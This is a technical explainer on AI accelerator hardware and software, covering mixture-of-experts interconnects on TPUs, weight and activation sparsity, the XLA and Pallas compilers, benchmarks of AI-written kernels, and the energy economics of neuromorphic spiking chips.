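### Mixtures of experts

A mixture-of-experts layer also uses a small part of its weights for each input, but that part is a few experts, each made of ordinary dense matrices. A small network called the router picks the experts, so the model can grow without doing much more arithmetic per token. DeepSeek-V3, the example in *Rethinking Network Topologies for Cost-Effective Mixture-of-Experts LLM Serving* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2026), has 256 experts and sends each token to eight.

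With 64 chips, each chip holds four experts. It calculates attention for its own users' tokens, then sends each token to the chips that hold its chosen experts. Those chips run the experts and return the results, which the original chip adds up. If a token consists of 8,192 bfloat16 numbers, sending it to experts on eight other chips takes 131 kB each way in every mixture-of-experts layer. Both exchanges are all-to-all, and their exact sizes are unknown until the router has chosen the experts.

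Published estimates of how much time this exchange takes vary. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite an average of about 47% of execution time in *UBEP*, and Choi and colleagues cite up to 59% on a 96-GPU system. Liu, Liu and colleagues also built faster exchange software for Huawei's 384-chip system. It cut exchange time by up to 52.4% but time per token by at most 11.1%. If both figures come from the same runs, the exchange originally took about a fifth of the time per token.

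Distance was part of the problem there too, even though Huawei's network has switches. Reaching memory on the other half of the same chip package took 218 nanoseconds, compared with 929 nanoseconds through one layer of switches and 2,500 through two. The older software split the sending work by token count and ignored these differences, so some chips finished early and waited for the slowest.

### Why Google changed the network for serving

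In a mixture-of-experts model, any chip may have to send a token to any other. Gupta and Mugazambi give this traffic as the reason for Boardfly. TPU 8t keeps the torus, which works well when chips mostly exchange data with their neighbours, as in dense training.

Boardfly puts four chips on a board with direct links between them, and joins eight boards by copper cable into a group of 32 chips, with a link between every pair of boards. Optical switches connect 36 groups, for 1,152 chips, of which up to 1,024 are active. Each board has 16 outward links and uses 11 inside the group. The remaining five per board give each group 40, enough for a direct link to each of the other 35 groups. A message therefore needs at most seven hops: three to reach the chip linked to the destination group, one to cross to that group, and three to reach its destination there.

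*How To Scale Your Model* uses one microsecond per hop in an exercise about an older TPU. At that rate, for a model with 60 expert layers and two exchanges in each, hops would take up to 1.9 milliseconds per token in the torus and 0.8 in Boardfly. The difference is small at 20 tokens a second per user, which allows 50 milliseconds per token. At 400 tokens a second, only 2.5 milliseconds are available, and hops in the torus could take most of that. Google claims up to 50% lower latency for workloads with heavy communication. TPU 8i's unit for combining results from several chips also sits next to the network links, so the data doesn't have to travel to the compute circuits and back.

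Choi and colleagues argue for cheaper networks like the torus. They modelled DeepSeek-V3 on 64 and 256 chips, using measurements from Nvidia's H100, and gave each chip the same total link bandwidth in every design. On 64 chips, large all-to-all exchanges took about three times as long on a torus as on a network with enough switches to connect every pair of chips directly. They also modelled a related design, the full mesh, which links each chip directly to all the others in its row, column and stack. The torus and full mesh still delivered 20.6 to 56.2% more tokens per dollar, because switches are expensive and software can hide much of the waiting by splitting a batch in two and computing one half while the other is in transit.

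The technique needs large batches. A limit of 15 milliseconds per token makes the batches too small, and under that limit the network with switches produced the most tokens per chip, though still not the most per dollar. Choi and colleagues did not model Boardfly, but like the full mesh and the torus, it relies on direct links instead of packet switches. In their results, the full mesh, with its shorter paths, beat the torus. The torus would probably have served Google well enough if users could wait longer for answers, but TPU 8i is meant to answer quickly, which is the reason to use Boardfly.

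### Zeros scattered through a matrix

A mixture of experts skips whole matrices. Pruning is meant to save work within a matrix by setting the least important weights to zero, but it saves very little on a dense array. In the 3×3 grid worked through earlier, two of the nine weights were zero, so 4 of the 18 multiplications were unnecessary. The calculation still took six cycles because data has to pass through every cell, whatever weight the cell holds.

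One way round this is to pack the matrix more tightly before loading it. *Evolution, Challenges, and Optimization in Computer Architecture* (2024) describes a proposal called Sparse-TPU, which merges columns whose nonzero weights don't collide. In its example, a 6×6 matrix passes through a 3×3 array in three rounds instead of the four a dense matrix would need. Another way is to store the weights in compressed form and restore the zeros just before they enter the array, as in *Sparse-on-Dense* (2026). This reduces memory traffic, but the array still multiplies by the zeros. Compression also requires storing the position of each surviving weight. When half the weights are zero, the list of positions can take up as much space as the surviving weights.

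Regular patterns avoid most of this. In the 2:4 pattern that Nvidia's GPUs support, at most two of every four consecutive weights are nonzero, so two bits are enough to record each one's position. *Periodic Online Testing for Sparse Systolic Tensor Arrays* (2025) describes how a systolic array can use the same pattern. Each cell stores two weights, receives four inputs at a time and multiplies only the two it needs. It handles four inputs with two multipliers, but needs some extra circuitry to select the right inputs. Larger blocks of zeros need no special circuits. If they cover 64×64 or 128×128 weights and line up with the hardware's tiles, the software can skip those tiles and do the rest as a series of smaller dense multiplications, as *S³* (2026) explains.

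However, models tolerate scattered zeros better than zeros in regular patterns. *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists perplexities for pruned versions of Llama 7B, an older open model. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. The table gives the better of two pruning methods.

| Weights set to zero | Pattern | Perplexity |
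|---|---|---|
| None | | 5.47 |
| 50% | Scattered | 6.88 |
| 50% | 2:4 | 11.3 |
| 60% | Scattered | 10.4 |
| 70% | Scattered | 68.8 |

Setting weights to zero in the pattern that lets Nvidia's chips run nearly twice as fast harms a model more than setting 60% of them to zero in scattered positions. When half the weights were zero and scattered, every earlier method that Lu and colleagues tested on an H100 was slower than multiplying the full matrix, zeros included.

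Their own method puts as many of the surviving weights as possible into the 2:4 pattern. About 18% don't fit, and it moves most of these into gaps elsewhere in the matrix and records their original positions in a compact code. This is faster than dense multiplication when the model is producing tokens, and it cuts memory use by about 21% on one model with 30 billion weights. It is slower when the model reads a prompt. That fits the roofline model, since fetching fewer bytes only helps when the chip is waiting for memory.

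### Zeros in the activations

Activations can also be zero, in far greater numbers. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) added a small penalty during training that pushed over 99% of the activations inside the feed-forward layers to zero, with almost no loss of accuracy. In a model with 2 billion weights, an average of 24 neurons per layer stayed active for each token. On H100 GPUs, with custom routines, the model ran 20.5% faster and trained 21.9% faster than the dense version.

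That is a small gain for removing 99% of the activations. Part of the reason is that this type of feed-forward layer has three weight matrices, and the chip must multiply by all of one to find out which neurons are active before it can skip nearly all of the other two. Cetin and colleagues estimate that these layers account for over 80% of the arithmetic in a larger model, so skipping this work would remove more than half of the total, enough to double the speed. Most of that gain is lost because the remaining work is irregular, and the GPU does it on its general-purpose cores instead of its much faster tensor cores. Neuromorphic chips, by contrast, have circuits designed to do work only for active units.

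The gains grew with model size. Training the sparse model was 1.5% slower than training the dense version at half a billion weights and 11.6% faster at 1.5 billion. Both sets of measurements come from Nvidia GPUs, and zeros are likely to be harder to exploit on a TPU. The matrix units of Nvidia's earlier A100 are 4×4 in 16-bit arithmetic, while a TPU v4 array is 128×128, so a TPU needs a much larger block of zeros before it can skip a tile.

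Some research needs extreme sparsity for reasons other than speed. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models with as few as one in a thousand weights nonzero, because models with so few connections are easier for people to understand. The parts of the network responsible for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in dense models of the same quality. The researchers struggled to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models understandable. They call such models "extremely inefficient to train and deploy" and doubt that sparse models will ever match the best dense ones.

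## Compilers and the cost of unusual operations

Cetin and colleagues made their sparse language models faster than dense ones by using custom kernels, routines that each run one operation on one kind of chip. Most researchers instead write a few lines of Python and rely on a compiler, a program that translates code into the chip's instructions. Compilers produce fast code for common operations, but their code for an unusual operation can run many times slower than the chip allows.

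### From Python to the chip

In PyTorch, a framework many researchers use to write their networks, a line or two of code can define a layer that multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix, adds a constant to each sum and replaces negative results with zero. *TorchTPU* (Basile, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes how this code reaches a TPU. PyTorch first records the operations as a graph, here a multiplication, an addition and a maximum. Google's TorchTPU software translates the graph into StableHLO, a standard set of array operations, and Google's compiler, XLA, turns that into a program for the chip. Code in JAX, Google's own framework, also goes through XLA.

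The compiler's last stage works close to machine code, packing instructions into bundles that can each start work on several parts of the chip at once. According to *CLiS* (Tsai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the matrix unit does the multiplications while a separate vector unit handles element-by-element steps such as additions and exponentials. A good schedule lets the vector unit finish one tile while the matrix unit multiplies the next.

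Much of XLA's benefit comes from fusion, which merges several operations into one. Suppose the layer multiplies a 4,096×8,192 matrix of activations by an 8,192×8,192 weight matrix in bfloat16. At peak speed, a Trillium chip does this in 0.6 milliseconds and produces 67 MB of results. If each operation ran separately, the chip would write those results to HBM, read them back to add the constants, write them again and read them again to remove the negatives. These four transfers would take 0.16 milliseconds in total, over a quarter of the multiplication time. A fused program does both extra steps on each tile while the tile is still on the chip. Basile and colleagues report that TorchTPU runs 50% to more than 100% faster when it fuses operations than when it sends them to the chip one by one.

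XLA plans memory and data movement in advance, so it compiles each program for arrays of fixed sizes. A program compiled for 1,000 tokens cannot process 1,001. The developer can compile another version, which takes time, or pad every text to one of a few standard lengths. A text of 1,100 tokens padded to 2,048 wastes 46% of the positions. Basile and colleagues want XLA to accept any size up to a set limit without recompiling, but as of April 2026 they were still working on this.

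### Branches that depend on the data

Fixed plans also make it slow to treat some numbers differently from others. A GPU runs its threads in groups of 32, and the threads in each group all execute the same instruction, as AI Engineer's *GPU programming and kernel optimization* explains. If threads in a group need different branches, the group runs the branches one after the other, with some threads idle each time. The group skips any branch that none of its threads need.

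A TPU core has a single thread. On Trillium, one vector instruction operates on 8×128 = 1,024 numbers of 32 bits each (Tschand, Hong and colleagues, 2026, *JAXBench*). When a program makes a separate choice for each number, XLA typically has the chip calculate both branches for every number and then select the right results. The chip can skip a branch if a single decision covers the whole array.

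Suppose ten of 1,024 numbers need a slow calculation of 100 instructions, and the others need a single instruction. The TPU runs all 101 instructions on every number. A GPU processes the numbers in 32 groups, so running everything on every group would take 32 × 101 = 3,232 group instructions. If the ten exceptions fall in one group, the GPU needs only 32 + 100 = 132, because the other groups skip the slow calculation. If they fall in ten different groups, it needs 1,032. With a hundred scattered exceptions, almost every group contains at least one, and the GPU loses almost all of its advantage. Branches therefore run efficiently on a GPU mainly when neighbouring numbers take the same path.

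### Writing a kernel by hand

When the program XLA generates is too slow, an engineer can write a kernel in Pallas, an extension of JAX that lets them choose the tile sizes and when to copy data between HBM and on-chip memory. *Ragged Paged Attention* (2026) describes how a separate compiler, Mosaic, handles these kernels and bypasses most of XLA. The two compilation paths merge just before the final machine code.

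Tschand and colleagues compared eight hand-written Pallas kernels with XLA's versions of the same operations. On a plain matrix multiplication, the hand-written kernel was no faster, because XLA already reached about 79% of the chip's peak. On a form of attention that serves many users with texts of different lengths, the hand-written kernel was 16.3 times as fast as XLA's version.

That attention kernel still leaves the matrix unit almost idle. Llama 3.1 405B has 16 query heads for each key-value head, so the chip can do at most about 16 operations for each byte of KV cache it reads, far below Trillium's ridge point of about 560. The kernel is faster because it avoids rereading the same data.

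### Capsule networks

Pallas did not exist when researchers tried to make capsule networks fast. These networks, an experimental design for image recognition, replace single activations with capsules. In one version, each capsule has a 4×4 matrix that represents the position and orientation of part of an object, and a probability that the part is present. It predicts the matrix of each capsule in the next layer by multiplying its own matrix by a learned one:

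$$V_{ij}=M_iW_{ij}$$

Here M_i is the matrix of capsule i, W_ij is the learned matrix that links it to capsule j, and V_ij is capsule i's "vote". For example, a nose capsule and a mouth capsule might both vote on the position of a face. If their votes agree, the image probably contains a face. A routing procedure compares the votes over several rounds and gives more weight to those that agree. A convolutional capsule layer repeats this across the image, with votes from a small neighbourhood at each position.

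An ordinary convolution can sum all its products at once, as the columns of a systolic array do. Capsule votes must stay separate until the routing procedure has compared them, so each sum in the first step has only four terms. On a 128×128 array, at most 4 of the 128 cells in a column would do useful work, compared with 9 for a depthwise convolution.

*Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (Barham and Isard, 2019) found that convolutional capsules ran reasonably efficiently on a CPU but were hard to run well on GPUs and TPUs. Compilers for those chips relied on a small set of highly tuned kernels, none of which matched the capsule operation. The easiest and fastest solution in both TensorFlow and PyTorch was to build the operation from existing ones, but the resulting program copied and rearranged about a hundred times more data than the calculation needed.

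Barham and Isard also tried tools that generate new kernels automatically. One of them, Tensor Comprehensions, took about 17 minutes to find a kernel faster than a hand-tuned GPU version. That wait would be acceptable for a finished product, but a network has many operations, and a researcher may change them often. The tools were also unreliable. On an ordinary two-dimensional convolution, the result was still eight times slower than it should have been after an hour of searching.

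Fast kernels for each operation would not have solved the whole problem, because each kernel needs its data in a particular order. Compilers such as XLA chose an order for the expensive operations and inserted steps to rearrange the data between them. Barham and Isard argue that this holds back research more widely, because hardware runs large, inflexible kernels best, frameworks are built around them, and there is then little reason to support anything else. Their evidence is detailed but comes mostly from one operation and the tools of 2019. Capsule networks became a standard example of the hardware lottery, Sara Hooker's term for when ideas win because they suit the available hardware and software.

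### How much code moved between chips in 2023

Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023) measured the problem in *The Grand Illusion*. They listed every function in TensorFlow (2,718), PyTorch (2,898) and JAX (1,091), and ranked them by how often they appeared in a large collection of public Python files. From each framework they took the 20 most-used functions and five random ones from each tenth of the ranking. Removing duplicates and functions they could not test left 63 to 65 per framework. They adapted the frameworks' own tests and ran them on an Nvidia T4 GPU and a TPU v3.

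| Framework | Functions that failed some or all tests on the GPU | On the TPU |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% |
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% |

Popular functions were no more reliable, and PyTorch's 20 most-used functions failed on the TPU 46% of the time. Of the 43 PyTorch functions that ran on both chips, 35 were more than ten times slower on the TPU. The largest slowdown was for `argsort`, which returns the order that would sort a list. It took 0.16 milliseconds on the GPU and 948 milliseconds on the TPU. A two-dimensional convolution took only 1.5 times as long on the TPU.

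The JAX results show that the chip itself was not the main cause. On the same TPU, 97% of JAX functions passed, and 56 of 61 were faster than on the GPU. Google had designed JAX with TPUs in mind, while PyTorch reached the TPU through an awkward translation layer. The extreme slowdowns probably also include a lot of compilation and start-up time, because the frameworks' tests use small inputs. They are a poor guide to how fast a large model would run.

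### PyTorch on TPUs in 2026

Google has since replaced that translation layer, PyTorch/XLA, which dated from 2020. According to *Introducing TorchTPU* (Simpson, 2026), developers had to mark which parts of their code to compile, compilation was slow, and they could not run operations one at a time, which PyTorch users expect to be able to do. Google started its replacement, TorchTPU, in mid-2025 with Meta's PyTorch team and published the code on 20 October 2026. It supports about 450 basic operations, and moving a model to a TPU can be as simple as changing "cuda", the name for Nvidia GPUs, to "tpu". The team checked that the 5,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, run without further changes.

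This is a big improvement on 2023, but the two tests measure different things. Mince and colleagues tested functions because popular models would favour the operations that everyone already supports. The other test has this bias because it used the 5,000 most-downloaded models.

A model that runs on an accelerator may still run slowly. Simpson notes that changing one word will not give peak speed, because developers often choose a model's dimensions and operations to suit GPUs. For example, Basile and colleagues frequently see attention heads with 64 numbers each, while current TPUs work best with 128 or 256. Ibarra and colleagues describe how Google's engineers, when tuning Qwen3.5 for Ironwood, had to optimise kernels for choosing and running the experts and for the layers that replace attention.

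### Attention for video

Engineers have put more effort into attention than into almost any other operation, yet methods that work on GPUs can still fail on TPUs. Tsai and colleagues at Google studied models that generate video, where a five-second clip at 720p can involve 75,000 to 120,000 tokens. These tokens all attend to one another, so the chip has to process the keys and values in blocks.

Softmax is the difficulty. It takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. Large scores would overflow the number format, so kernels first subtract the largest score seen so far. Suppose the first block has scores of 100 and 98. After subtracting 100, the exponentials are 1 and 0.135, and their total is 1.135. If the next block contains a 101, the kernel must now subtract 101 instead. It corrects the old total by multiplying it by 0.368, which gives 0.418,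 and then adds 1 for the new score.

On a TPU, the vector unit finds each maximum and makes each correction, often leaving the matrix unit idle. Tsai and colleagues examined the compiled program for Wan 2.2, an open video model, on Ironwood. Removing these two steps shortened the schedule for one block from 23,185 instruction bundles to 17,556. Bundles that used the vector unit but not the matrix unit fell from 6,858 to 384.

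The kernel chooses the amount to subtract before it processes the blocks. It first subtracts the average key from every key, which leaves the result of softmax unchanged and ensures that the largest score for each query is at least zero. Each score is the dot product of a query and a key, so the largest score can't exceed the length of the query vector times the length of the longest key vector, a limit that takes little compute to calculate. If the range between zero and this limit is narrow enough for the number format, the kernel uses a fixed shift. Otherwise, it falls back to the old method for that attention head.

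Across two video models on Trillium and Ironwood, this reduced attention time by up to 24.0% and generation step time by up to 19.6%, without a measurable loss of quality. Typical gains may be smaller. For a five-second clip on Ironwood, removing the two steps saved 7.5% of the generation step time. Tsai and colleagues also adapted three GPU methods for TPUs, and each either gave no speedup or produced invalid results. One of them, FlashAttention-4, corrects the totals only when the maximum rises past a threshold, but it must still find every block's maximum.

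### Networks for molecules

Some networks that simulate molecules use a less common operation to guarantee that the predicted forces on the atoms rotate with the molecule. They combine two features only in ways that respect rotation. Two vectors, for instance, can form a dot product, which does not change when both rotate together, or a cross product, which rotates with them. A cross product uses only 6 of the 3×3×3 = 27 possible combinations of input and output components. Networks such as MACE and NequIP apply larger versions of these products to every pair of neighbouring atoms, then add up the results for each atom.

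Before 2026, researchers using Nvidia GPUs could choose between two libraries of fast kernels for equivariant neural networks, one from Nvidia and one open-source. On TPUs, they had to rely on XLA to compile e3nn, a general-purpose library. Peltre, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *E3J*, wrote kernels for both kinds of chip and needed different algorithms for each. On Trillium TPUs, their kernels made the networks' basic operation about ten times as fast as XLA's version, and force prediction with complete networks about five times as fast.

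Fixed array sizes are also a problem in atomistic simulations, because the number of neighbouring pairs changes as atoms move. Simulations usually reserve a list of fixed length, fill the empty places with pairs that point to a dummy atom, and recompile only when the list overflows. The dummy atom can receive a very large number of useless messages, so the E3J kernels skip the dummy pairs.

The kernels use 81% of the maximum memory bandwidth on both Trillium and Nvidia's H100, or 1.33 terabytes a second on Trillium and 2.7 on the H100. Better software has removed most of the performance penalty for using a TPU, but the H100 is still about twice as fast because its memory has about twice the bandwidth.

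### Kernels written by AI

If AI systems could write such kernels, an unusual operation would no longer need a specialist, but early results were poor. *MultiKernelBench* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven language models on 285 kernel-writing tasks for Nvidia, Huawei and Google chips. Tschand and colleagues report that the best model got only 8.4 to 10.5% of the Pallas tasks right on its first attempt. One reason is that models have far less code to learn from in Pallas than in CUDA, Nvidia's kernel language, so they often call functions that do not exist.

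*JAXBench*, from July 2026, has 50 tasks for Trillium. Seventeen are operations from real models and the rest are combinations of common steps. With only a short description of the chip, Gemini 3 Flash wrote correct kernels in 5.8% of attempts. Giving it selected TPU documentation and example code raised this to 37.3%, and it solved 48 of the 50 tasks at least once.

*MaxKernel* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, September 2026) used a group of agents built on the more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents plan a kernel, compile it, test it against a slow but correct version, measure where the time goes and try again. The next table gives average speeds relative to XLA and includes Autocomp, an earlier tool that Tschand and colleagues tested.

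| | All 50 tasks | Eight tasks with hand-written kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Autocomp with Gemini 3 Flash | 1.36 | 1.60 |
| MaxKernel, best of five parallel runs | 1.62 | 2.32 |
| Human experts | | 2.02 to 2.08 |

MaxKernel solved all 50 tasks and beat the hand-written kernels on average. Wang and colleagues kept hand-written kernels out of the documentation the agents could search, but those kernels are public, and Gemini may have learned from them in training. A kernel counted as correct if its outputs were within about 1% of the reference, or up to 10% for some tasks.

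The benchmark is weaker evidence about operations like capsules. For the 33 combined operations, Tschand and colleagues chose array sizes at which XLA already reached at least 60% of the matrix unit's peak, so a kernel that does the same arithmetic can be at most 1.67 times as fast. Capsule networks ran into trouble because existing software ran them far below that level. Wang and colleagues also tried newer operations from open models, including DeepSeek-V4's sparse attention and the layers that replace attention in Qwen3-Next, and report faster kernels for those too. A researcher with a new operation can already give the agents a slow version in ordinary JAX as a reference. But if the operation leaves most of the matrix unit unused or mainly waits for HBM, the agents will face the same hardware limits as a human expert.

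## How neuromorphic chips compute

Engineers design most neuromorphic chips to run spiking neural networks, in which a unit sends a spike only when its internal state crosses a threshold. Unlike a TPU, a neuromorphic chip computes mainly when a spike arrives.

### The spiking unit

The most common unit is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It keeps a number V, the membrane potential, from one time step to the next. At each step the unit multiplies V by a leak factor b, which is less than 1, and adds the weights of the inputs that have just sent a spike:

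$$V_t=b\,V_{t-1}+\sum_i w_i\,s_{i,t}$$

Here s is 1 if input i spikes at step t and 0 otherwise, so the sum needs no multiplications. When V reaches the threshold, the unit sends a spike and V resets to zero.

Suppose a unit has a leak factor of 0.5, a threshold of 1, and three inputs, A, B and C, with weights 0.6, 0.7 and −0.4.

| Step | Inputs that spike | V after the leak | Weights added | New V | Output |
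|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | |
| 2 | none | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | |
| 3 | B | 0.15 | 0.7 | 0.85 | |
| 4 | A | 0.425 | 0.6 | 1.025 | spike, V returns to 0 |
| 5 | A and C | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | |

If A and B had both spiked at step 1, V would have reached 1.3 and the unit would have fired immediately, so the timing of the inputs matters as well as their number. The unit did five additions, one for each spike that arrived, while an ordinary neuron with three inputs does three MACs in a single pass. The spiking unit also had to apply the leak and check the threshold at every step, even at step 2, when nothing arrived.

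To use such units in place of ordinary ones, developers have to express activations as spikes. In rate coding, an activation of 0.6 becomes three spikes in a window of five steps. A window of T steps can express only T + 1 values, so *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives* (Yan, Bai and colleagues, 2024) matches a five-step spiking network with an ordinary one that has 3-bit activations. Matching 8-bit activations takes 255 steps. Another code represents a value by the arrival time of a single spike. This method needs fewer spikes but more precise timing.

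### Loihi 2

Intel's research chip Loihi 2 has 128 cores and room for about one million neurons and 120 million synapses, the weighted connections between neurons, according to *Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2* (2026). Each core stores the weights and states of its own neurons. *Event-driven Robust Fitting on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2025) describes the steps a core follows. Spike messages from other cores enter a synapse block, which looks up the matching weights and adds them to a running total for each neuron. A neuron block then runs a short program for each neuron, and the core sends out messages for the neurons that fire. If 20 of a layer's 1,000 inputs spike in a step, the core reads only the weights for those 20.

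The cores have no common clock, but they synchronise at the end of each time step. A core holds up to 8,192 neurons, or fewer if each neuron needs a lot of memory. If the chip uses all its neurons, it has only about 115 synapses for each, while a neuron in a large language model has thousands of inputs.

The first Loihi, from 2018, offered one type of neuron and spikes that were either on or off. On Loihi 2, developers can write their own neuron programs, and a spike can carry an integer of up to 32 bits. Unlike on-or-off spikes, these graded spikes require the synapse to multiply its weight by the integer, but *Efficient Video and Audio processing with Loihi 2* (2023) reports that the extra energy is insignificant. Graded spikes let the chip run fairly ordinary networks while sending messages only for nonzero activations. Developers can also program a neuron to send a message only when its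 value changes, so the still background of a video produces almost no traffic.

Local memory makes some common operations awkward. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that normalises a layer's activations, which requires the sum of their squares. No neuron can read another's state, so the model includes dedicated neurons that receive a message from every neuron in the layer.

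Inputs can move through the chip in pipelined or fall-through mode. In pipelined mode, which suits reading a prompt, a new input enters at every step and all the layers work at once, giving the highest throughput. In fall-through mode, which suits generating text, the next input waits until the previous one has left the network, so only one layer is busy at a time but each answer arrives sooner.

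The largest Loihi 2 system is Hala Point, which Intel delivered to Sandia National Laboratories in the United States in 2024. It has 1,152 chips with 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, in a case the size of a microwave oven (Intel, 2024). It draws at most 2,600 watts.

### Other designs

IBM's TrueNorth, from 2014, also has about a million neurons, spread over 4,096 small cores. It is less flexible than Loihi 2, with a fixed type of neuron, on-or-off spikes and no learning on the chip. SpiNNaker 2, from the Technical University of Dresden and the University of Manchester, instead runs neuron models as software on 152 small general-purpose cores per chip. Added MAC units let the cores run ordinary neural networks too.

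IBM's NorthPole, from 2023, keeps the memory layout but does not use spikes. Its 256 cores multiply dense matrices of 8-, 4- or 2-bit numbers, using weights from 224 MB of on-chip memory. Like Groq's chips, it avoids reading weights from DRAM, and its energy use does not depend on most of the network's neurons being inactive.

Some researchers go further and do the arithmetic inside the memory, which is called analogue in-memory computing. A grid of adjustable resistors holds the weights. The chip applies the inputs as voltages along the rows, and each resistor passes a current equal to the voltage times its conductance, which represents the weight. The currents in a column add up on the wire, so each column produces a weighted sum without the chip reading out any weights. Converting that current into a digital number can take more energy than the arithmetic. In *TimeFloats* (2024), a design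 for 64-element products, the conversion takes 2.4 picojoules and the multiplying and adding take 1.3. A spiking unit can avoid the conversion by adding up the current over time until the total crosses its threshold. *Memristor-Based Spiking Neural Network Accelerator for Bio-inspired Interception Task* (2026) estimates that such a design uses 12.7 times less energy than a digital one, based on a simulation of 30 hidden neurons. Real resistors also vary and add noise to the sums.

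### When spikes save energy

A dense layer does one MAC per connection. A spiking layer does one addition for each spike that arrives over the connection, which comes to T × r additions, where T is the number of time steps and r is the firing rate, the average share of steps in which an input spikes. Spiking therefore saves energy when

$$T\times r<\frac{\text{energy of a dense connection}}{\text{energy of one spike}}$$

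The usual estimate uses Horowitz's 45-nanometre energy values for 32-bit floating point, 4.6 picojoules for a multiply-accumulate (MAC) and 0.9 for an addition, so a spiking network breaks even at 5.1 spikes per connection. By this estimate, a spiking network with four time steps would use less energy than an equivalent conventional network even if every unit fired at every step.

That comparison is too generous, because developers rarely serve dense networks in 32-bit floating point. *Binarized Neural Networks* (Hubara, Soudry and El-Yaniv, 2016) lists Horowitz's values for 8-bit integers as 0.2 picojoules for a multiplication and 0.03 for an addition, which raises the break-even to 7.7. But a sum of thousands of 8-bit numbers does not fit into 8 bits. With 32-bit integer additions, at 0.1 picojoules each, the break-even falls to 3.

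Dense and spiking networks must also fetch each weight from memory. A dense layer reads it once, while a spiking layer reads it again for each spike unless the chip can hold it between steps. Reading 64 bits takes 10 picojoules from an 8 KB memory and 100 picojoules from a 1 MB memory, so reading an 8-bit weight takes 1.25 or 12.5 picojoules.

| What the estimate counts | Dense, per connection (pJ) | Spiking, per spike (pJ) | Break-even T × r | Break-even firing rate with 10 steps |
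|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating-point arithmetic | 4.6 | 0.9 | 5.1 | 51% |
| 8-bit integers, 8-bit sums | 0.23 | 0.03 | 7.7 | 77% |
| 8-bit integers, 32-bit sums | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 30% |
| The same, with weights from 8 KB memory | 1.55 | 1.35 | 1.15 | 11% |
| The same, with weights from 1 MB memory | 12.8 | 12.6 | 1.02 | 10% |

When memory reads use most of the energy, lower-energy arithmetic saves little, and a spiking network uses less energy than a conventional one only if the average connection carries fewer than about one spike in the whole time window. *All in one timestep* (2025) cites an estimate that additions account for only 1% of the energy of a spiking version of VGG16, an image-recognition network. *Towards an Expressivity-Normalized Energy-Demand Comparison of ANNs, RNNs, and SNNs* (Kranzlmüller, Esser and Kutyniok, 2026) also counts the energy of reading and writing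 inputs and running sums. On its figures, a multiply-accumulate operation takes as much energy as 25 additions without memory access and a spike takes as much as 16, so the two networks break even at about 1.6 spikes per connection.

These figures leave out the energy of sending spikes between cores and the zeros in the dense network, which a well-designed chip can also skip. Yan and colleagues include both. They set the energy of sending a spike to a neighbouring core at 3 picojoules, based on the first Loihi, because each spike travels as a separate message with its own routing information. Activations that travel in a steady stream take only 0.25 picojoules per bit. A dense network with 3-bit activations therefore uses 0.75 picojoules per connection for transport, a quarter of the energy of one spike. A spiking network that runs for five steps matches that at a firing rate of 5%. In their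 full model, with 4-bit weights, the break-even rate is 5.7%.

They then recorded how often the units in real networks fired and put those rates into the model. The table shows the results for VGG16 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Energy is relative to the matching dense network, so a value below 1 means the spiking network uses less energy.

| Time steps | Accuracy with rate coding | Firing rate | Energy with rate coding | Energy with one spike per active unit |
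|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.1% | 5.5% | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 90.7% | 6.4% | 1.03 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 91.8% | 7.1% | 1.41 | 0.79 |
| 7 | 93.1% | 8.2% | 2.24 | 1.00 |

With rate coding, the network breaks even only at a window too short for good accuracy. Single-spike coding does better, but the calculation reuses the recorded activations and leaves out the circuits that time the spikes. According to *Large Language Models with At Most One Spike per Neuron* (2026), these circuits, weight storage and traffic between cores can dominate the energy use of digital chips, and fewer spikes do not reduce the energy they use.

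Transformers do worse. In Yan and colleagues' tests, transformer units spiked in about 30% of steps, so often that sending every unit's state at every step took less energy than sending only the spikes. Over 15 steps, each unit therefore sends 15 bits, compared with 4 in a dense network. In the study's energy model, a spiking version of the language model Llama 2 7B used 3.8 times as much energy as its dense counterpart.

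These results depend largely on the assumed energy of a message. When Yan and colleagues assumed that sending a spike takes the same energy per bit as streaming, the spiking network used less energy in all 12 of their VGG16 comparisons, up from one with the original value. They also count transport energy separately for every connection, although one message can serve all the neurons it reaches on a core, so they probably overstate transport's share of the total. Their result justifies caution about rate-coded image and language models, but it is weaker evidence about chips with efficient messaging.

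Spiking networks compare better with dense ones when the input unfolds over time, as sound does. A dense network handles a photograph in one pass, while a spiking network needs T steps. With sound, a dense recurrent network also has to run for all T steps. On Kranzlmüller and colleagues' figures, the spiking network then saves energy on its connections at any firing rate. It still has to update every neuron at every step, and each update takes about as much energy as handling three spikes. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs, each firing 1% of the time, the update adds about 30% to the energy of the ten incoming spikes. With 100 such inputs, the update takes three times as much energy as the spikes. The spiking network may also need more neurons for the same accuracy. In the group's small experiments, widening a network improved its ability to tell inputs apart more for ordinary networks than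 for spiking ones.

### Batches and large models

Highly active networks use a lot of energy on these chips because each event carries a large overhead. One synaptic operation on the first Loihi took about 15 picojoules, according to *Low-Power Neuromorphic Hardware for Signal Processing Applications* (2019). That is about 500 times Horowitz's figure for an 8-bit addition alone.

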